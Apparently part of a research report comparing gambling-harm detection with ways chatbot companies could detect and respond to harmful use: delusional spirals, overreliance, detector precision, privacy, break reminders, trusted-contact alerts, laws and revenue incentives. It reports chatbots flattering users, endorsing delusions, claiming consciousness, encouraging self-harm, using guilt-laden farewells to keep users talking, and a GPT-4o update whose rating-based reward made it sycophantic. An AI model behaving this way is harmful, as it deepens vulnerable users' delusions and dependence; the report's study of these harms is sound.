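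*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people already known to have developed or deepened delusions while using chatbots. A language model checked the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour and labelled 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. By a stricter measure, it agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other.

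Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal flags (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%). Every log came from someone in serious difficulty, however. Among ordinary users, a much smaller share of the model's flags would be correct, because such thoughts are far rarer and more of the flagged messages would be jokes, fiction or song lyrics.

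Signs of reliance are much more common than visible harm. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika. Behaviour linked to emotional overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking comfort or deferring to the chatbot's judgement, appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and visible harm in 12 (10.5%). A detector that flagged every conversation with such behaviour as harmful would be right at most one time in six. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend acting on patterns that recur and combine, not on a single sign. Open-source models could satisfactorily detect 12 of the 14 behaviours studied, though some behaviours were so rare in the sample that the result may not hold for other users.

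Subtle signs in ordinary language seem much less useful. Sehgal and colleagues tried to identify people with depression symptoms from their word choice. People with more symptoms wrote "I" and "me" more often and used more absolute terms, but the best model had an AUC of only 0.591. It flagged 49% of the people with symptoms, and 34% of the people it flagged had symptoms. If people had been flagged at random, about 25% of them would have had symptoms, because 195 of the 766 participants did.

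### What the chatbot replies

In a delusional spiral, a user's false belief and the chatbot's agreement strengthen each other, so the chatbot's replies are worth checking too. A company can run classifiers on them to count how often the chatbot flatters the user, endorses something false, claims to have feelings or fails to respond properly to a crisis.

In the 19 harmful logs, more than 70% of the chatbot's messages contained flattery or affirmation. In 37.5% of its messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it implied that it was conscious. After users disclosed suicidal thoughts, it discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases, and in about 10% it encouraged or assisted self-harm.

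Flattery is less clearly useful for identifying users in danger. Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of unharmed users, and they defined flattery broadly enough to include summarising what the user had just written. In the depression study, the chatbot's overall flattery score was almost the same for people with and without symptoms, at 3.86 and 3.83. A chatbot that flatters everyone may do the most damage to a few vulnerable people, but counting compliments won't identify them. A chatbot agreeing that someone is poisoning the user is a much more specific signal.

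Conversations also tended to continue longer after certain messages. When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot claimed to be conscious, the rest was more than 50% longer. Such messages might keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed may also be more likely to prompt them.

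User ratings can miss harm, because a person whose suspicions a chatbot has just confirmed has no reason to complain. In feedback that Claude users chose to submit, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment got more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues found that false beliefs came mainly from a chatbot agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely from the chatbot inventing them.

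A chatbot's replies, unlike a user's behaviour, can be tested before anyone gets hurt. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals and had newer models write the next reply in each. Another model then checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. Of the replies checked for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, 86.2% showed it in the original logs, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4.

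That comparison exaggerates the improvement. The researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any new set of replies would look better. When they reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. This is regression to the mean, as with gambling limits. Comparing 50.3% with 15.6% is fairer and still shows a large improvement, but some newer models did worse than older ones from the same company.

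Conversation length also matters. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same log, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. Safety tests that use only short conversations could miss this increase. Long conversations therefore deserve closer monitoring, even if the user's behaviour hasn't changed.

These differences between models limit how far the older evidence applies. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which also generated most of the replies in the 19 harmful logs. If a newer model endorses fewer delusions, spending the same number of hours with it could be less risky, and a detector trained on old logs would need new labels.

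### The gambling markers, one by one

The table pairs each of the main gambling markers with the closest thing a chatbot company could measure. Several of these counterparts are only suggestions and were not tested in any of the studies described here.

| Gambling marker | Closest chatbot counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Amount staked | Messages or words sent | Also high for programmers and writers |
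| Losses | None | Use has no running cost to most people |
| Repeat deposits | Paying for more use after reaching a limit | Most users never pay |
| Declined deposits | A failed subscription payment | At most monthly, and often just an expired card |
| Cancelled withdrawals | Deleting an account or saying goodbye, then returning | People also return for ordinary reasons |
| Loss chasing | None; perhaps asking for the same reassurance again and again | Requires reading messages |
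| Speed of play | Time between messages | Depends on typing, voice and the length of replies |
| Time and night play | Minutes a day, share of use at night | Weak link with harm |
| Rising or erratic play | The same calculations for messages or minutes | A new job can have the same effect |
| Range of products | Range of tasks and topics | May only mean that the chatbot is useful |
| Use of safety tools | Ignored break reminders, abandoned time limits | Few people may use the tools |
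| Contact with customer service | The conversations themselves | Far more text, and far more private |
| Age | Stated or estimated age | Does not describe behaviour |

The largest gap in chatbot logs is financial data. A chatbot company has almost no equivalent of gambling losses or of the payment markers, which had the highest evidence scores in gambling research. Most of the remaining markers measure engagement, which was not especially strong evidence of harm in gambling either.

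Markers of failed attempts to stop may transfer better. The Reddit user in the study by Shen and colleagues, for example, kept deleting their account. A company could count how often someone deletes an account and opens another, if it keeps enough information to connect the two. Like cancelled withdrawals, repeated deletion may be too rare to identify many people.

Change markers need only small adjustments for chatbot logs. The method that compares a slot player's day with their own usual range works equally well for messages, though it again misses people who were already in trouble at the start. A company would also need to track the variety of topics, because the Reddit users often escalated by using chatbots for more purposes.

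Chatbot logs can contain signals that are absent from an ordinary betting account, including signs of distress, lying and damaged relationships. Users may say that they have stopped seeing friends, can't sleep or want to die. They may ask the chatbot "should I shower or eat first", a phrase Sharma and colleagues give as an example of severe dependency. A log can also contain the harmful event itself, such as a reply that confirms a delusion.

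### What happens with a million users

Suppose a chatbot has one million weekly users, and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are emotionally reliant on it in a harmful way. A detector with 70% sensitivity finds 1,050 of them and misses 450. The formula from the gambling example gives its precision at different levels of specificity.

| Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
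|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,050 | 199,700 | 0.5% |
| 99% | 1,050 | 9,985 | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1,050 | about 1,000 | 51% |

At 80% specificity, which is typical of the gambling models, a chatbot company would flag a fifth of its users. Even at 99%, more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimates, comparing the task to testing for a rare disease.

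The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's detection system, and the company did not publish that system's sensitivity or specificity with it. A classifier with a specificity of 99.85% would flag 0.15% of users even if none of them had a problem. One that had no false positives but missed half the cases would also flag 0.15% if the true figure were 0.30%. To find out whether 0.15% is too high or too low, the company would need a separate check, such as having clinicians interview a random sample of both flagged and unflagged users.

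Waiting for a second flag could reduce false alarms. Suppose the detector has a specificity of 99% and the company acts only on people flagged two weeks in a row. If the detector's errors are independent from week to week, it will find 49% of the 1,500 people, or 735, and wrongly flag about 100 others, for a precision of 88%. In practice, precision would be lower because the errors won't be independent. For example, a novelist writing about suicide will trigger the detector both weeks. Waiting is also a bad idea when someone may be about to kill themselves.

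### Heavy use that does no harm

Counting hours and messages would flag many people who are fine. Software development made up about 40% of the Claude conversations in Anthropic's sample, and it had one of the lowest rates of disempowerment. A company could avoid many false alarms by leaving such work out of a user's total, but it would then miss people like Dina in the earlier example, who can't make a decision at work without the chatbot.

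Role-play is harder to deal with because a character's despair is weak evidence of the user's. Nguyen and colleagues read their transcripts and removed 41 that consisted only of storytelling. A company with millions of users can't sort transcripts by hand, but it also can't safely ignore fiction, since escapist role-play was the most common type of compulsive use in the Reddit study. Someone who role-plays until three every morning may never write a worrying sentence outside the story, so their usage data might be more informative than their words.

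Attachment can also be harmless. A widower who chats with a companion app every evening, sleeps well and still sees his friends would score high on time, regularity and affection. A detector needs some evidence of damage or lost control, such as cancelled plans, lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down, before it treats him as at risk. People don't always mention these to a chatbot, which is one reason a detector that avoids bothering people like him will also miss some who need help.

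### The privacy of reading chats

Researchers have limited who sees the conversations they study. Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers automatically and kept only the labels, so they did not read the conversations. Sharma and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations, and read its summary of each group instead of individual chats. Nguyen and colleagues had permission to read the transcripts, and analyzed them with open-source models on their own computers to avoid sending the transcripts to another company.

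These methods work well for estimating how common a problem is. They protect people less when a company wants to identify and help a particular user, because it has to attach the result to an account. A label such as "possible psychosis" is sensitive even if no employee has read the conversation, since it could leak or a court could order the company to hand it over. If the classifier is wrong about nine out of ten people it flags, most of those exposed to these risks will not even have the condition.

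Sehgal and colleagues conclude that their depression model is too weak to justify silently screening private histories. People may also find screening unwelcome, since they may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else because they believe no one is watching. If they learn that certain words lead to a warning or a restriction, some will stop using those words, and the detector will become less accurate.

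A company could reduce the intrusion by checking message content only after usage data suggest a problem. That may be reasonable for compulsive use, but it would fail for delusions and suicidal intent, which can appear in a short daytime conversation that usage data wouldn't flag. The company could also check the chatbot's replies for dangerous content. A classifier would still have to process the conversation, but its label would describe the reply, so the company could correct its product without keeping a record about the user.

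### Asking the user

In the Australian betting study, asking customers how satisfied they were with their gambling improved detection far more than five extra months of records did. Chatbot companies could ask users a similar question about their chatbot use. This would be less intrusive than searching old conversations for signs of harm, and users could decline to answer.

OpenAI has already shown that surveying users is practical. Phang and colleagues put an 11-question survey in a pop-up on ChatGPT's website and got 4,076 replies. They could compare answers with conversations for about 400 people, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the emotional classifiers more often. But people chose whether to reply, and most questions were about how they saw ChatGPT, not whether it was harming them.

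*How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of database work, used shorter questions about dependence. It asked people how much they agreed that they overuse language models and whether they thought they were dependent on them. Earlier research had found that answers to these questions, along with two on frequency and session length, correlate with an 18-item dependence scale. This correlation only shows that the two questionnaires agree with each other. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, existing dependence scales poorly matched young adults' own view of their dependence, so it is not obvious whether a company should trust the scales or users' own judgment.

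A proper test would follow the Australian study's design. Researchers would train a detector on usage data alone, then add one question, such as "Do you use this chatbot more than you want to?", and see how much better it identified people whom a clinician had judged to be in difficulty. The Australian study checked one survey answer against others from the same sitting, and using a clinician's judgement would avoid that weakness.

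The question would probably work best for compulsive use, since people who have tried to cut down and failed usually know it. It might also identify some lonely people who are uneasy about how much they rely on a chatbot. It would be unlikely to identify someone like Carl in the earlier example, who believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, because he could honestly answer that he uses the chatbot no more than he wants to.

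## What chatbot companies do when a user seems at risk

Chatbot companies have borrowed several responses from gambling and added some that a betting site could not use. The table lists them from mildest to most forceful. Most examples come from ChatGPT.

| Response | What triggers it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | A long session | A pop-up that is easy to dismiss |
| Crisis message | Signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | A helpline and encouragement to contact someone |
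| Changed replies | A sensitive topic or a dangerous request | A more careful answer or a refusal, sometimes from another model |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Signs of serious danger | For adults, a warning that OpenAI may notify their contact |
| Age estimation | Signs that the user is under 18 | A restricted version of the service |
| Time limit | A set amount of use or time of day | No access until the limit resets |
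| Ban | Being under 18 | No access to some or all of the service |

OpenAI has not published figures on how these measures affect users. Researchers have run trials of a few similar measures, mostly on people who were not at risk.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT's reminder reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" In OpenAI's announcement, the two buttons below it are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the trigger as "extended use" but does not specify a number of minutes.

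The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that safety researchers suggested reminders after a four-week trial OpenAI ran with MIT found that the heaviest users had the worst outcomes, but that they weren't sure how hard to push the product team. The trial can't show that the extra time harmed those users, though. If lonely people chat more, a reminder could shorten their sessions and leave them just as lonely.

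In the Danish experiment, the closest gambling test of a reminder like ChatGPT's, hourly reality checks did not reduce the total amount casino players staked. ChatGPT's reminder will probably have little effect on total use either. OpenAI could test this by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of the people who would normally see it and comparing the two groups' use over the next month.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that warns users about problems in a chatbot's replies. It sends each exchange to a second language model, which looks for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery or claims to have human feelings. If it finds one, a small label appears under the reply, and the user can click on it for an explanation. Forty-five frequent chatbot users tried the extension for two weeks. Nearly all said they had become more aware of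 the risks, but this did not necessarily change how they used chatbots. A study this small could easily miss a modest effect. One participant did report putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much flattery the replies contained.

Designers can also make a chatbot more awkward to use. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) gave 24 people short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and six modified versions. One version blurred each reply unless the user held down four keys at once, and another wrote only one sentence at a time. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding, and gave people a stronger sense that the text was their own.

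Chen and Gero wanted to keep people involved in their own writing, not to reduce chatbot use. Their results are most relevant to someone like Dina in the earlier example, who asks a chatbot to approve every decision at work. They are less promising for Amy, who role-plays until three in the morning, because when researchers slowed down an online roulette game, people bet less but played for longer.

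### Crisis messages and helplines

When someone writes about suicide or self-harm, ChatGPT can show a local helpline and encourage them to contact emergency services, a professional or someone they trust. OpenAI also trains it to refuse requests for instructions on either.

Researchers usually test these safeguards by sending a chatbot prepared messages and grading its replies. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of such research, describes a study of 9,000 replies in which commercial chatbots sometimes gave information that could make a suicide attempt deadlier. Another study found that chatbots did not adequately direct people to crisis services. The DelusionEval tests described earlier also graded only the chatbot's replies.

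These tests are cheap, put nobody at risk and can reveal a dangerous reply before a user sees it. But they can't show whether a real person who sees a helpline number will call it, or whether the call will help. Withholding the number from a random group of suicidal users would be unethical, but a company could randomly vary the wording, or compare a plain phone number with a button that starts a chat with a counsellor, and then ask users who agree to be contacted how they are doing.

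Gambling research has no close equivalent, but personalised feedback for gamblers worked better when a therapist delivered it. A message that connects the user directly to a trained person therefore seems more promising than one that only displays a phone number.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegations that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the company never ended a conversation or alerted his parents. If so, the company detected the danger but failed to respond adequately.

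OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its answer to the complaint, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It adds that he told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it.

Both numbers could be correct. The count of 100 referrals doesn't measure whether any of them helped, and a user who has already ignored several may well ignore the next. British gambling operators have to evaluate whether their interventions work. Under a similar rule, a chatbot company would have to try something else once a user had repeatedly ignored the same advice.

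No court has decided the case. In January 2026 a judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including this one, be coordinated, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). In August, Ethan Schulman, the San Francisco judge now in charge, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The main legal questions are whether OpenAI owed Adam Raine a duty, whether ChatGPT was defective and whether it caused his death. The court had not resolved any of them when lawyers reviewed the case in Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*.

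### Changing how the chatbot replies

A company can also change the chatbot's replies by retraining the model or moving a sensitive conversation to a different one, as ChatGPT sometimes does. This is the only intervention for which a large trial has measured what happens to users over several weeks.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compares five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, that differed in how strongly they encouraged a relationship with the user. To make them, the researchers identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with behaviour such as simulating emotion and claiming personal experience, and added or subtracted different amounts of it. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of the versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four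 weeks.

The table shows how much higher people scored with the warm versions than with the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on the chatbot between sessions | +2.7 |
| Willingness to share personal information | +2.5 |

Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only 4 points more in the twentieth, so a company that tested new replies for a day would overestimate how much people like warmth in the long run.

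Users grew most attached to moderately warm versions. The typical model released in 2025 was already mildly warm by the same measure, so making replies less warm should reduce attachment somewhat. But when Fang and colleagues randomly varied the voice and the topic of conversation, they detected no significant effect on loneliness, dependence or problematic use.

The people in the Kirk trial were ordinary adults who each talked to the same version throughout, so the results don't show what happens when a company makes a chatbot colder after someone already loves it. Many users were distraught when Replika removed its erotic role-play. Switching a vulnerable user to a colder model mid-conversation could cause similar distress when the person most needs support.

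### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Since September 2025, parents who link their account to their teenager's can get an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. Heise online's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* notes that OpenAI introduced these alerts after the Raine lawsuit. In May 2026, OpenAI began offering adults a similar feature called Trusted Contact.

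An adult user nominates another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. If OpenAI's system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that the company may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, which they aim to do within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets a short message explaining that self-harm came up and encouraging them to check in. The message includes no part of the chat.

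The staff review should prevent many false alarms, which lets OpenAI use a lower threshold for the automatic system. But the reviewers can't help people the system misses. OpenAI has not published how many alerts it sends, how many are justified or what happens to the users afterwards.

Low take-up could be the biggest limitation, as it is for optional safety tools in gambling. Roughly 1.2 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 1% of them had nominated a trusted contact, alerts could be sent for only about 12,000. People with nobody to nominate can't use the feature.

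The Norwegian phone trial gives some reason for optimism, since calls from a person reduced gambling more than letters did. But the callers were trained to talk to customers, while a trusted contact is a friend or relative who gets a link to some guidance. The warning might helpfully prompt a user to call that person before the alert goes out. It might also lead the user to stop mentioning suicide to ChatGPT, or to remove the contact, which they can do at any time.

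### Age estimation, time limits and bans

Companies reserve their strictest measures for minors, so they first have to work out which users are minors. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is a minor from account details and behaviour, such as the times of day when the person is active. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age to get full access.

If 10% of users are under 18, and the system correctly identifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults, half of the people it restricts will be adults, and one in ten minors will still get the adult version.

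Parents can also set hours when a teenager whose account is linked to theirs can't use ChatGPT. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day for a few weeks. Neither company has published what happened to the teenagers affected.

The closest evidence on losing access comes from the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people became slightly less lonely when they gave up AI assistants for two weeks. Some asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. But participants' mood and general well-being did not improve. Of the participants, 84.4% mainly used ChatGPT for productivity, and people could take part only if they were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

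The trial also blocked many AI services at once, whereas a ban by one company leaves the others available, and some may have weaker safeguards. Users can switch services just as gamblers move to another operator, and even more easily when the alternatives are free. A ban may also be painful for people attached to a particular character. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) compares the distress of losing an attachment figure to bereavement.

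### The chatbot can carry out a response or undo it

An online slot machine can display a message but can't discuss it with the player. A chatbot can ask someone at 3 a.m. when they last slept, suggest that they tell a friend what is wrong, or end a story, and it can adapt to their answers. The callers in the Norwegian trial did something similar, and a chatbot could do it for millions of people at little cost. None of the trials described here tested such chatbot interventions on people with problematic use.

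A chatbot can show a break reminder and then undo its effect in the next reply by encouraging the user to keep talking. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study, users of AI companions said that constant follow-up questions drew them back in. One man told his companion that he felt down, and after some encouragement he wrote that he felt better. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to say more about his feelings and offered to keep talking.

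*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested replies of this kind in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly gave each person either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from real apps, and let everyone stay for up to ten more minutes. The manipulative replies, which included appeals to guilt, significantly increased engagement, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. Five of the six companion apps the researchers audited used such tactics.

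These participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so the size of the effect could be quite different for someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year. Still, a company that wants its break reminders to work should check what its chatbot writes when people try to leave, because answering "good night" with another question undermines the reminder.

### Laws that require reminders

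New York's companion law requires companion chatbots to remind all users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 requires the same reminder for minors, with a suggestion to take a break. Both laws also require companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to crisis services. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists laws in 12 states that require reminders every hour or every three hours, and four of these states require hourly reminders for minors. The US House of Representatives has passed a bill, the KIDS Act, that would require a reminder every three hours.

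A reminder after three hours of continuous use would not reach most of the people described so far. Every participant in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged less than half an hour a day, and the man with five virtual lovers would usually have stopped before the first reminder. The rule's effect also depends on how a company defines continuous use. If a five-minute pause resets the clock, someone could chat all night without seeing a reminder.

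The reminder would reach people in very long sessions, some of whom are in serious trouble. But a standard notice probably won't change the mind of someone who has become convinced over several weeks that a chatbot is conscious.

*Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, from UW-Milwaukee, summarises an opinion paper in which Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could do harm. They point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know their companion isn't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding deepens attachment. If a chatbot is an isolated person's only source of support, a reminder that it isn't human may make the person feel more alone. In the worst case, the person may want to leave this world to join the chatbot. One young person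 who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

The claim that reminders are ineffective is better supported than the claim that they are dangerous. *CompanionSim* (2026) cites studies in which standard disclaimers had little effect, but nobody seems to have run a trial showing that reminders harm isolated people. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo present the danger as a possibility and accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts.

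Knowing that they are talking to an AI may also affect how close people feel to it. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), 492 people took part in online conversations designed to build closeness quickly. A language model created more closeness than human partners in the more personal conversations, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. This supports telling people at the start that they are talking to an AI, but it is weaker evidence for repeating the message three hours later to someone who deliberately opened a companion app.

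Lawmakers could reduce the risk by setting separate rules for reminders to take a break and reminders that the chatbot is not human. The objection doesn't apply to break reminders, and a company could pause the "not human" reminders while a user is in crisis. California's rule combines both in one message, so even if it helped teenagers, it would be hard to tell which part had worked. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to see one reminder, the other, both or neither.

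### The proposed Addictive Design Act

The *Addictive Design Act of 2026*, which Representative Becca Balint introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would prohibit companies from offering under-18s a chatbot with addictive design features. It defines these as elements designed to imitate human behaviour, build an emotional relationship or keep the user on the chatbot. Its examples include typing bubbles, avatars, using personal information from earlier conversations, and keeping a conversation going for more than two hours.

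A two-hour limit is stronger than a reminder because the user can't dismiss it. But the bill doesn't require a break afterwards, so a teenager could open a new conversation immediately. The study of hour-long gambling breaks wasn't randomised, but it suggests that lawmakers who want to reduce total use should require a gap between conversations.

Shorter conversations might protect teenagers even if their total chat time stayed the same. In the DelusionEval tests, chatbots more often failed to discourage self-harm after a long history of messages. Starting a new conversation would remove that history, unless the chatbot carried it over.

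But splitting up conversations can scatter the signs of suicidal intent across chats. To connect them, a company has to keep information from earlier chats, which the bill lists as an addictive feature. The company could argue that it keeps the information for safety and not to build a relationship, but an explicit exception in the bill would be clearer.

The evidence for restricting memory is also weak. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some chatbots access to a person's previous chats, and this had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found them. The case for restricting relationship-building is stronger, because warmer chatbots in the same trial increased attachment. None of the trials described here tested typing bubbles or avatars.

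The size of the penalty is unclear. The bill sets it at $5,000 per violation and treats a related series of events as a single violation. The *Addictive Design Act Section by Section* from Balint's office describes it as up to $5,000 for each young person affected. For a service with a million users under 18, the total could range from $5,000 to $5 billion, depending on which reading a court adopted.

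The bill's findings describe restricting these features as the "only effective means" of protecting young people, which goes well beyond the evidence. But the bill would authorise $3 million for research and require companies to give the funded researchers the data they request, with penalties of up to $10 million for refusing. Researchers could use the data to check whether teenagers who are cut off after two hours stop or start another chat.

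## What chatbot companies gain from heavy use, and who checks them

People may use a chatbot less if the company makes it less warm or ends conversations after two hours. A gambling operator loses revenue when its customers gamble less, and the heaviest 1% of online customers provide more than a third of revenue. Chatbot companies have more mixed incentives, because they pay for the computing power behind every reply and earn money in several ways.

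| Source of revenue | What an extra hour of use does for the company |
|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Adds computing costs, but may make the customer less likely to cancel |
| Free and paid tiers | May bring a free user up against a limit that a paid plan would raise |
| Advertising | Creates more chances to show an ad |
| Add-ons in companion apps | Creates more chances to sell extra features |

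### Subscriptions

Suppose a subscriber pays $10 a month and each hour of chatting costs the company 10 cents in computing. The company makes $8 a month after computing costs from someone who chats for 20 hours, but loses $5 a month on someone who chats for 150 hours. It still gains if moderate use becomes a habit that keeps people subscribed. Someone who chats for 60 hours a month and stays for two years brings in $96 after computing costs, six times as much as someone who chats for 20 hours a month and cancels after two months. If computing fell to 2 cents an hour, even the 150-hour subscriber would be profitable.

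A subscription company therefore has reason to want regular use, but much less reason to want extreme use. It also can't earn more than the subscription price from anyone, so it has no customer equivalent to the gambler who loses £10,300 in a year.

Heavy use can bring in little revenue, as it did at Character.AI. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (Liu, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's bankruptcy, gives figures from the company's former chief executive. The service had more than 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it, but revenue was running at just over $30 million a year, or about $1.50 per user. The service cost millions of dollars a month to run.

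Most of that revenue came from subscriptions at $9.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. If all of it came from subscriptions, about 250,000 people were paying, or one user in 80. A small group therefore provided most of the revenue, as in gambling, but subscribers paid the same however long they chatted.

### Advertising

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. OpenAI announced in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that by the end of August the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. That was about 2.5% of the company's total revenue, according to Jeong's *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (2026).

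OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users and earns at most about $1 a year in ad revenue from the average one. A subscription to Go, its $8-a-month plan, brings in $96 a year. For now, the company would lose far more from one cancelled subscription than from one free user who cuts down. That could change, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, or about $100 for each of today's users.

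OpenAI could increase its ad revenue without longer conversations by showing more ads. In March, about 85% of users were eligible to see ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases, so someone who asks twice a week which sofa to buy may be worth more to advertisers than someone who role-plays every night.

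OpenAI also set itself some limits. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." For its initial test of ads, it ruled out showing them to anyone it believed to be under 18 or near sensitive topics such as mental health. The rule on sensitive topics removes ad revenue from the conversations in which distress is most obvious, but not from the same person's other conversations.

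*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT's ad system chooses an ad by interpreting what a user wants over several turns of a conversation. Similar software could help detect distress. In gambling, one commercial platform could already use a single algorithm for both promotions and safer-gambling messages.

These figures don't show how much chatbot companies depend on their heaviest users. Forrest and McHale could calculate this for gambling because they had the revenue from each account. OpenAI's announcements give totals, and Character.AI's former chief executive gave averages. An analyst would need each account's use, revenue and computing costs to calculate the cost of helping the top 1% of users cut down.

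### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, is a well-documented case in which user approval and return visits influenced a chatbot's behaviour. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too focused on pleasing users. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

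The problem came partly from how OpenAI trains its models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

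An invented example shows how this can produce a flattering chatbot even if nobody at the company wants one. A user asks about a bad business idea. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 10% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.63. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.60.

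OpenAI then tried the new version on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. These users were also more likely to come back daily, four employees told The New York Times. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before a launch. It released the update because of the good results from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

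The episode shows that OpenAI let approval and return visits outweigh its own staff's doubts. It doesn't show that the company trained ChatGPT to maximise time spent, because a thumbs-up measures approval. Claude users also gave above-average ratings to conversations that Anthropic's classifier flagged as risky, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI.

The worst harms would also have been hard to detect in a small trial, even if OpenAI had looked for them. At the rate the company later estimated, about seven people in a test of 10,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week, too few to tell whether a new version made things worse.

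The withdrawal only partly fixed the problem, because OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user tests look good.

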